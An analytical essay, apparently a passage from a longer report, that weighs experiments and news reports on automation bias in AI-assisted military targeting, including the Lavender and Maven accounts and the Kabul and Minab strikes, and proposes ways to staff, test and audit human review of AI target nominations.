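Both pairs of figures can be misread. The first pair covers rounds with correct advice as well as rounds with wrong advice. In the study's statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

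The rejection rates are probably much too high. They are based on 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then be counted as rejecting good advice. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice (77%), that would explain about 200 of the 229 recorded rejections. The study is good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it doesn't establish how much good advice they rejected.

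It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, and their training may have helped. They were also much better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

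Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference. The adviser in this experiment was wrong equally often under both descriptions, though the cadets' instinct to trust a well-tested system more seems sound.

The cadets' task resembles the step in real targeting where an analyst compares a picture with known features, but it leaves out most of the rest of the process. The aircraft were all military, so no one could mistake a civilian for a target, and there was no queue of further cases. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, because the cadets had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

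### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey that used the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They also measured each person's background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience.

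People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, because these people know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a reviewer who takes a short familiarisation course could be more likely to accept bad advice than one who takes none.

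The differences are small, though, and the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The survey also counted every change of answer, including changes to the right one, so a higher rate of switching isn't necessarily worse. Less surprisingly, people switched more often when the picture was harder and less often if they had done well in practice.

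People followed a human analyst slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was "extensively tested", but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. They apparently considered an unfinished program more reliable than a partly trained person, which matters for systems that armed forces use while developers are still improving them.

### When there is nothing to check against

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher rates of deference. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.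 The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

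How humanlike the robot was made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict in a plain text box, and in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which has no humanlike form. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they did not treat the two mistakes as equal.

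When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, even though the agreement was random and carried no information. In a targeting log, this agreement would look like two sources confirming each other.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unlike military target identification and call for tests with trained personnel. Participants had to answer from memory and could not look at the symbol again. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable to change an uncertain answer. The cadets, who had the picture and a guide, followed wrong advice far less often. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees only a line of text and a coordinate is more likely to behave like Holbrook's participants than like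 the cadets.

### Experiments closer to a weapon

In an experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each through the sight of a simulated remote gun. The cadets had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels imitating those of a commercial detection program, some had wrong labels and some had none. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

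The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the project, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The sample was also small. Even in the most precise of the four analyses, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by 50% without the effect reaching statistical significance.

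More worrying, the cadets did badly in one scenario, in which a stranger came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, because most of them shot. In blurrier footage, the figure for the camera was 14%. Correct labels didn't measurably help in this scenario. In a second scenario, where the stranger merely walked past with a phone, cadets were right about 94% of the time.

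The largest test with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). It built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It found algorithm aversion and no automation bias. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

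This study is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines. But it compares responses to two sources of advice, so it would not show whether participants approved too many strikes from both. A lower approval rate also doesn't show that people refused the right targets. The extra detail might have helped them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, or it might only have made every recommendation look better founded. Shereshevsky also calls it a single study with clear limitations. Participants knew that nobody would die, and they had no commander waiting for the next target.

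Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether officers catch the AI's mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that automatic cues didn't improve performance at times of day when people were alert, but detection with the cues held up as they tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. A reviewer near the end of a night shift may therefore be more confident when wrongly identifying a target.

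None of these experiments put wrong nominations into the normal workload of serving reviewers and counted how many they caught. That would be the most direct measure of what the human check achieves.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Reports on the war in Gaza describe far more deference to the machine than the Israeli experiment found. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published an account of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. The two outlets had earlier described Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures. According to Common Dreams, the reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

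According to Abraham's article, as excerpted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, without requiring them to examine why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that the person was male. They did this even though they knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

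Nover writes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the Guardian's parallel report gave a total of 37,000 potential targets. If a tenth of those were errors, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. The 10% figure is uncertain because it depends on who counts as a militant and how the targets were checked.

The Israeli military disputed the account of human involvement but didn't deny that Lavender existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military said the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions.

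Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, write that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide, such as the 20-second claim, were probably incorrect. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and don't set out the evidence. Responsible Statecraft, which publishes foreign policy commentary, still treats Lavender as the best-documented case of rubber-stamping. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, some of which used AI, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

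The length of the reviews therefore remains in dispute. The two accounts also differ about who was at fault. Automation bias is a failing of the person at the screen. But if commanders knew the error rate, accepted it and told officers they need not look at the intelligence, an officer who spent 20 seconds was following the rules, and better training would have changed little.

This may also help to explain the difference between Gaza and the experiment. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* had to judge a strike themselves, whereas the officers Abraham interviewed said their superiors had already approved the lists. Soldiers can be sceptical of an algorithm in a survey and still approve its targets when their orders and workload leave them no opportunity to question it.

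Even a conscientious officer could have caught very few of Lavender's errors by checking whether the person was male. That check would stop an attack on a woman marked by mistake, but not on a man with a loose connection to a militant group. The officer needed the raw intelligence to catch the second kind of error.

### The targeter who stopped doubting

Katrina Manson's account, summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), describes an American army artillery specialist who distrusted the targeting software at first but came to trust it. The specialist recalled clicking "accept, accept, accept", approving one potential target after another with little insight into why the software had flagged them.

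One person's recollection can't establish how common this is, or whether any of the accepted targets were wrong. Accepting nearly all the flags was right if nearly all of them were correct. But the change from doubt to routine acceptance fits a pattern in the research. People see little point in checking an aid that has been right hundreds of times, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that they make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

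A more accurate model can do less good than its test results suggest, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose that 10% of a system's nominations are wrong and an alert reviewer catches 90% of the errors. The errors that get through amount to 1% of all nominations. Developers then cut the error rate to 1%, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 10% of the errors. The errors that get through still amount to 0.9% of all nominations.

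The number of targets adds to the pressure on the people checking them. Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets a day would require about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large command could provide if it thought the work important enough. Responsible Statecraft's argument that people can't verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day is therefore too strong as a general claim. Checking 5,000 a day would require more than 300 people. A few people couldn't check either number, even with fast software, and some staff at Central Command apparently expected the software to do part of the checking for them.

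### Kabul, 2021, and the case for machines

People also make terrible mistakes without AI advice, even with plenty of time to look. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, American drone crews followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack involving such a car. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The crews took his stops as further signs of a bomb, mistook his water jugs for explosives, and launched a strike.

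The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed a combination of mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new facts so that they fit an existing belief. His review also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. The crews had watched for eight hours without arriving at another explanation for what they saw, so a check that lasts much longer than 20 seconds can still fail.

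Cases like this underlie the argument for machines. Holbrook and colleagues, who are critical of overtrust, accept that most civilian deaths in American drone strikes were presumably unintended and at least partly due to human biases. Dobos and colleagues describe the optimists' case that software can reduce unintended deaths by quickly pointing out weapons, vehicles and people that a soldier might miss, which gives decision-makers better information in the short time they have. A detector also searches the whole frame the same way at the end of a shift as at the beginning.

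In Kabul, the software would most plausibly have helped by drawing a box around the child. Such software can detect people, and two minutes was enough time to call off the launch. The warning about a white Toyota was a harder problem, because a system that searched the city for white Toyotas making unusual stops would have relied on the same mistaken premise as the crews and might have flagged several more drivers.

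A useful warning also has to change somebody's decision. In the Australian experiment, correct labels made no measurable difference to the cadets who shot people holding cameras, and the undersea cues gave no advantage to operators who were alert. Machines might still help, since the Australian cadets had reason to distrust the labels, and a flashing alert about a child might have more effect than another word on a busy screen. But a detector's accuracy in a laboratory test isn't evidence that the people using it will make fewer mistakes.

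Shereshevsky argues that, in theory, AI could plausibly either improve the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets or produce large numbers of wrong targets that receive too little scrutiny, and that only empirical work can settle which occurs. Neither side currently has the rates of mistaken attacks with and without AI in similar operations that it would need to support its case.

### When the machine chooses what the reviewer sees

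In most of these experiments, participants judged cases that someone else had chosen. Targeting software also influences which cases come up for judgment. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI highlighting one building on a screen full of structures and heat signatures, while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander still decides, but the workflow has already determined which options the commander considers.

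A person reviewing a single nomination sees the evidence that led the software to select the object. If that evidence is misleading, it is likely to mislead the reviewer too. Human Rights Watch describes the reviewer as applying the law to a representation of the situation that the reviewer cannot test. Responsible Statecraft says an officer in this position ratifies a recommendation without verifying anything.

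How far that is true depends on whether the reviewer treats right and wrong nominations differently. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 people and 100 of those nominations are wrong, as the reports about Lavender would suggest.

| What the reviewer does | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
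| Distrusts the software and refuses half at random | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Checks only that the person is male, if a fifth of the errors are women | 900 | 80 | 8% |
| Examines independent evidence, and passes 95% of correct nominations and 10% of wrong ones | 855 | 10 | 1% |

The second reviewer refuses 500 nominations and would look suitably strict in any record of approvals. These refusals would reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but each approved target would be as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed it. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. Unless reviewers refuse mainly the wrong targets, algorithm aversion of the kind found in *Black Box Warfare* protects civilians only by reducing the number of strikes.

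The fourth reviewer removes nine-tenths of the errors, but needs information the software didn't use or can't distort, such as a fresh picture, the original intercept, or a map that names the school. A reviewer who sees only the same display will usually perform more like the one in the first row than the fourth, however careful they are. They can still catch errors visible on the screen, such as a box around a tractor or a coordinate in a river.

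Even the fourth reviewer can judge only the cases that reach them. If the software failed to detect the family behind the building, or ranked the one doubtful intelligence report too low to display, nothing on the screen would prompt the reviewer to look for what was missing. The experiments provide almost no evidence on how often people notice such gaps.

Checking nominations one at a time also doesn't address how many there are. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or reach them all. Shereshevsky, drawing on an article with the law professor Yuval Shany, gives the example of a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. A reviewer could correctly confirm every one of the system's targets without anyone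 asking whether the force needed to attack so many.

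## Organising a review that can stop a strike

The number of nominations also limits how closely reviewers can examine each one. GZERO Media puts Maven's capacity with language models at 5,000 targets a day. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 833 staff hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. Four people could cover a day's targets if they spent only twenty seconds on each, which would take 28 hours in total.

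### How many targets a staff can check

The arithmetic is

N · t = S · h

where N is the number of nominations a day, t the time each one gets, S the number of reviewers on duty and h the hours each of them spends reviewing. A commander can set any three of these, and the fourth follows.

| Reviewers on duty, eight hours each | Time per target at 5,000 a day | Targets a day at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
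| 4 | 23 seconds | 192 |
| 20 | 1 minute 55 seconds | 960 |
| 50 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 2,400 |
| 104 | 10 minutes | about 5,000 |

A commander who wants 5,000 nominations a day from a cell of 20 people has chosen reviews of under two minutes each, whatever the written procedure requires.

The table understates the number of reviewers needed, because nobody can study pictures for eight hours without a break. At six hours of actual reviewing per shift, ten-minute reviews of 5,000 targets need 139 people. Nominations also arrive in bursts. If they came evenly around the clock, 35 reviewers working at a time would be enough, but if half of the day's nominations came within four hours, keeping up would take about 104. With fewer, a queue would build up and the reviewers would come under pressure to hurry.

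However, American forces have attacked far fewer targets a day than the 5,000 the software can process. They made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the Iran campaign, or 500 a day, according to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026). Checking each of those for ten minutes would take 83 hours a day, or about 11 shifts, which is a small staff for a campaign of that size. So it makes sense to decide first which targets the force would attack, and then check those properly. The drawback is that the software's ranking then has more influence over which targets people look at.

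### What each reviewer sees, and when

One easy change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. An imagery analyst would see the picture with a box around the object, but no label or score, and write down what the object is. For a building, the analyst would describe its apparent use from the newest picture before opening the database entry. The box still directs attention to what the software selected, but without it the analyst might spend most of the ten minutes looking for the vehicle.

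People may still defer to the machine after giving their own answer. In the robot experiments described earlier, most participants changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Recording the reviewer's first answer makes the disagreement visible, so the software can send the case to someone else instead of leaving the reviewer to settle it alone.

At English breast-screening centres, two trained readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides. At some centres, the software hides the first reader's opinion from the second, showing only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examines whether hiding the opinion matters, using records of 1.12 million women.

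Seeing the first reader's opinion does influence the second reader, though not by much. Among women attending screening for the first time, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when the first opinion was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Hiding the opinion made no difference when the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, so second readers were apparently swayed only by a colleague's suspicion. A target nomination is also a positive finding, so a second reviewer who can see that the first approved it may be swayed in the same way.

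Cooper and colleagues caution that the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader could not see the first opinion. Hiding the first opinion had no clear effect on the number of cancers found.

A second reader can still add a lot. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers who could not see the first result found another 82, but they also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Similarly, if either of two targeting reviewers could put a nomination on hold, they would probably catch more wrong nominations but also delay more sound ones.

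The main objection is the time required, because reviewing all 5,000 targets twice would take 208 shifts. Two reviewers may also make the same mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other often missed it too. It would therefore help to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as a picture from another sensor or a current map, rather than just the same screen with the first reviewer's name removed.

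Both reviewers need the original picture, intercept or report beside any summary. In a short review, people are unlikely to open a record that requires a second login. Showing the originals crowds the screen, and sometimes the reviewer can't use them, for example when an intercept is in a foreign language or a report comes from a source the reviewer isn't cleared to see. Someone who can read the material then has to check it and sign the result.

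### When the answer should be no

Some targets need more review time than others. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 nominations are near homes, schools or clinics. Giving each of these an hour and each of the others five minutes would take 875 hours, slightly more than the 833 hours needed to give every nomination ten minutes.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm called for extra work of this kind, including real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper risk analysis, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former security officials told Allam that the administration also lowered the level of approval required for lethal force. That level also affects the depth of review, since a few senior officers can't read hundreds of files a day and a junior officer's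 approval is easier to get.

Extra checks help only if someone knows which targets need them. A rule based on the no-strike list would have put the Minab school in the five-minute queue, because the school wasn't on the list. It is safer to use several triggers, including public maps, houses visible nearby and any change to the site since the last assessment. In a dense city nearly every target would qualify, and the commander would have to accept fewer targets or find more reviewers.

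A review also needs a default for missing evidence. If the default is refusal, a nomination can't go forward if it lacks a recent picture or a stated location error, or if its review runs out of time. This protects against the most common failure, in which nobody makes a decision and the target stays on the list. But staff under pressure may type anything into a required field to get past it, and the rule will delay some real targets with incomplete files. The review therefore needs an override for cases such as troops under fire. The override should require a named officer and a reason that relates to the target, because "expediency", the reason reported for approving the flagged records before Minab, could justify overriding any check.

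Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target. People raised doubts before the attacks in Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab, but nobody put the targets on hold. A stronger arrangement would let any reviewer place a hold that only a named senior officer could lift, in writing. The commander could still order the attack, but would know about the objection.

The authority to stop a strike means little if using it damages a reviewer's career. A unit that ranks reviewers by the number of targets they process penalises every refusal, even if no rule forbids refusing. But reviewers who have nothing to lose may refuse whenever they are unsure, letting sound targets get away. Judging reviewers by how often they are right makes both problems easier to manage, but it requires cases with known answers.

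### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and the system records the share of these images that each screener finds. Under European rules, many airports have to retrain screeners who fall below a minimum and test them again before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

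People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of the targets they were searching for when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The wrong nominations that a targeting reviewer has to find are also rare.

Planted cases can help people spot things that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. When the researchers added 50 planted displays to 250 real ones, and told the students after each planted display where the letter was, the students found more of the letters in the real displays without raising more false alarms. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter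 depended on how often the planted displays contained it.

Chen and Howe were less successful. They compared two searchers per picture with one searcher who also got many planted targets, keeping the workload equal. The planted targets led people to report more targets, both correctly and incorrectly, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from everything else. The participants were also not professionals, and each experiment tested only a few dozen people.

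For targeting, planted errors are therefore more promising for measuring how well reviewers catch errors than for helping them catch more. Measuring also takes less reviewing time. At 1,000 nominations a day, 20 planted errors would take a little over three hours to review at ten minutes each, and the team would have 100 results after five days. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. Matching the proportion that Becker and colleagues used would require 200 planted cases a day, which would take 33 hours to review.

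The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport and found that about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners there had detected 88% of the planted items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere. The tests aren't comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a high score on planted images as proof that screeners find real weapons.

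A targeting unit would need a wide range of planted errors, such as a coordinate copied from the sender's own position, a track that has switched from one vehicle to another, a clinic still listed as the barracks it used to be, and a summary that omits a warning. If every test is a lorry mislabelled as a launcher, reviewers may learn to catch only that error. The test files also need supporting records, because a targeting reviewer can check other sources, while an airport screener judges mainly from the image. Old files later found to contain errors would be a good source of tests.

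A reviewer who misses a planted targeting error has approved an attack on a real place, whereas an airport screener who misses a test image harms nobody. The software has to withdraw the planted case before it reaches the commander, and the fire-control software should reject it separately in case the withdrawal fails. Testing reviewers during exercises is safer, though they may be more careful when they know it is an exercise.

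Other differences limit what carries over from screening. Cancers and weapons turn up in well under 1% of real screenings (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*), while the reported error rate for Lavender was about 10%. Radiologists also find out from biopsies and later check-ups who was right, but targeting staff often don't, so they may have few real errors on which to model their tests.

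### Signs that a review is only formal

Several patterns in a review log suggest that people are approving nominations without checking them, but each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Earlier stages already removed most of the bad nominations | Have a separate team recheck a random sample of approvals |
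| Reviews take only seconds | Reviewers did the work before opening the entry | Measure how long it takes just to open the required records |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | The screen didn't contain the evidence needed to find them | Give the same cases and screen to an expert with plenty of time |
| Written reasons repeat the machine's wording | The unit uses standard phrases | Ask for one relevant fact that the machine's summary didn't contain |

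Variation in review times can show whether reviewers adjust their checks to the risk. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on both a tank in open desert and a building in a town probably isn't doing so. Imposing a minimum time is a poor remedy because people can simply wait. Chen and Howe note that forcing people to search for longer didn't reduce misses in difficult tasks.

A low refusal rate proves nothing by itself because it depends on the quality of the nominations as well as the quality of the review. The refusal rate is

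r = e · c + (1 − e) · f

where e is the share of nominations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers refuse, and f the share of sound ones that they refuse. Suppose one unit receives nominations of which 1% are wrong, and refuses exactly those. Another receives nominations of which 20% are wrong, catches one in 20 of the wrong ones and refuses nothing else. Both units refuse 1% of their nominations. The first approves no wrong targets, while 19% of the second unit's approvals are wrong.

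Planted cases allow a unit to separate the two. Planted errors give an estimate of c, and sound cases with known answers give an estimate of f. The share of real nominations that are wrong is then

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and refuse 2% of sound cases and 5% of real nominations overall, about 3.8% of the real nominations are wrong. At 500 nominations a day, reviewers approve about four wrong ones. But if the planted errors were too easy to spot and reviewers catch only half of the real ones, the same refusal rate means that about 6.3% of nominations are wrong and reviewers approve about 16 wrong ones a day.

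### Machines that check machines

Software can recheck every nomination without hundreds of people. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well it works would also require knowing how many errors it missed and how many false warnings it gave.

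The function was one of dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The platform now also helps analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If the function finds a school that the database lists as a barracks, someone has to get the entry changed, or the next team may start with the same mistake.

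A second program is most useful when it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. Using a different company's model isn't enough if both models read the same outdated record.

| What the checking program uses | Mistakes it is likely to share with the nomination | Mistakes it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| The same database record | A false statement that is consistent with the rest of the record | Contradictions and missing dates |
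| The same picture, with a different model | Effects of camouflage, decoys or poor light | Errors peculiar to the first model |
| A newer satellite picture | Few, unless the change is invisible from above | New walls, separate gates and playgrounds |
| Public maps and websites | Few, unless the database drew on the same sources | Schools and clinics that someone has put online |

A unit can test whether two checking programs make independent mistakes by giving both the same 100 planted errors. Suppose each program misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, about four errors will get past both. If 15 get past both, the second program catches only five of the 20 that the first missed.

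Radiology offers some support for using software as a second checker. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British-style comparison, on 28,204 women, of two readers with one reader using software that marked suspicious areas. Two readers found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women and one reader with software found 7.02, but the method with software recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The result gives less support for using a program to check another program's summary, because the software in this study helped experienced readers examine the original images.

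More warnings also add to the staff's work. If the checking program flagged a tenth of 5,000 daily nominations, reviewing the flags at ten minutes each would take another 83 staff hours a day. Staff who can't keep up may start dismissing warnings, so a warning should put the target on hold until a person has resolved the warning.

The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag stale information even before it had a function to do so. Now that it has one, they have better reason to rely on it and may be less inclined to check for themselves. Planting errors would test how much the function misses and whether people still catch what it misses.

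### When waiting costs lives

The case for speed is that a real target can kill people while staff are checking it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helps leaders make "the right decisions faster than the enemy", Harding reports. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that AI's advantage extends to "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants limits on military AI, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for military AI because it processes information faster than any human team can.

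How strong this argument is depends on the target. If all lives count equally, a review costs more lives than it saves when

(1 − e) · q · L > e · c · H

Here e is the chance that the nomination is wrong, c is the chance that the review would catch the error, and H is the number of people a mistaken attack would kill. If the target is real, q is the chance that it attacks during the review, and L is the number of people it would then kill.

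Suppose that 5% of nominations are wrong, a ten-minute review catches 80% of the errors and a mistaken attack kills ten people. The review saves 0.4 lives per target on average. If a parked launcher has a 2% chance of firing within ten minutes and would kill five people, waiting loses about 0.1 lives on average, so the review is worthwhile. If the crew is already raising the missile, with a 50% chance of firing and 20 people at risk, waiting loses 9.5 lives, after allowing for the 5% of nominations that are wrong. For a building that has stood for ten years, waiting another ten minutes usually loses almost no lives. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out targets that escape and attack later, but it suggests that the argument for speed is strong for a small group of urgent targets and weak for most fixed ones.

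Ten minutes is also short compared with the time AI has saved. Cooper said that work that used to take hours or days now takes seconds. A force could use some of the saved time for review and still be much faster than before. Adding reviewers shortens the queue without reducing the time available for each check.

Careful targeting may also help a force win. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. This doesn't prove that caution caused the success, since better intelligence or easier missions could explain both. But a strike on the wrong building leaves the intended target intact, so catching an identification error also has military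 value.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, a bipartisan human rights commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the figures on review times and refusals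 that would show how serious the problem is. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill in Congress that would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons, as Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would also make a commander or operator verify each target with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This rule would last five years and exempt missile defence, where there is often no time for a second source.

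The requirement would stop a staff from using one program's output as the only confirmation of another's. But it only covers who or what produced the evidence, not whether the evidence is current or independent. The database entry for the Minab school would probably have passed, because people had written it. The bill also doesn't set a minimum for how much time or information a reviewer must have, although ARI asked Congress in June to require enough of both for "genuine judgment". The Pentagon would have to report to Congress on how far the rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, but not on how many of the attacks they stopped would have been mistakes.

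## Finding out afterwards whether the check worked

Judging a check later requires a record of what the reviewer saw and did. After the Minab strike, the Office of Senator Warnock (2026) asked for an inquiry into how staff chose the target, what part AI played and who approved it. Staff can answer some of these questions from memory, but a reviewer who handled hundreds of nominations that week is unlikely to remember any particular one.

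### What to record

| Record | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|
| The machine's output as the reviewer saw it, with the score, location error and any warnings | Whether the reviewer overlooked a warning or never saw one |
| The software version, model and settings | Whether the model caused the error, and which other nominations it may have affected |
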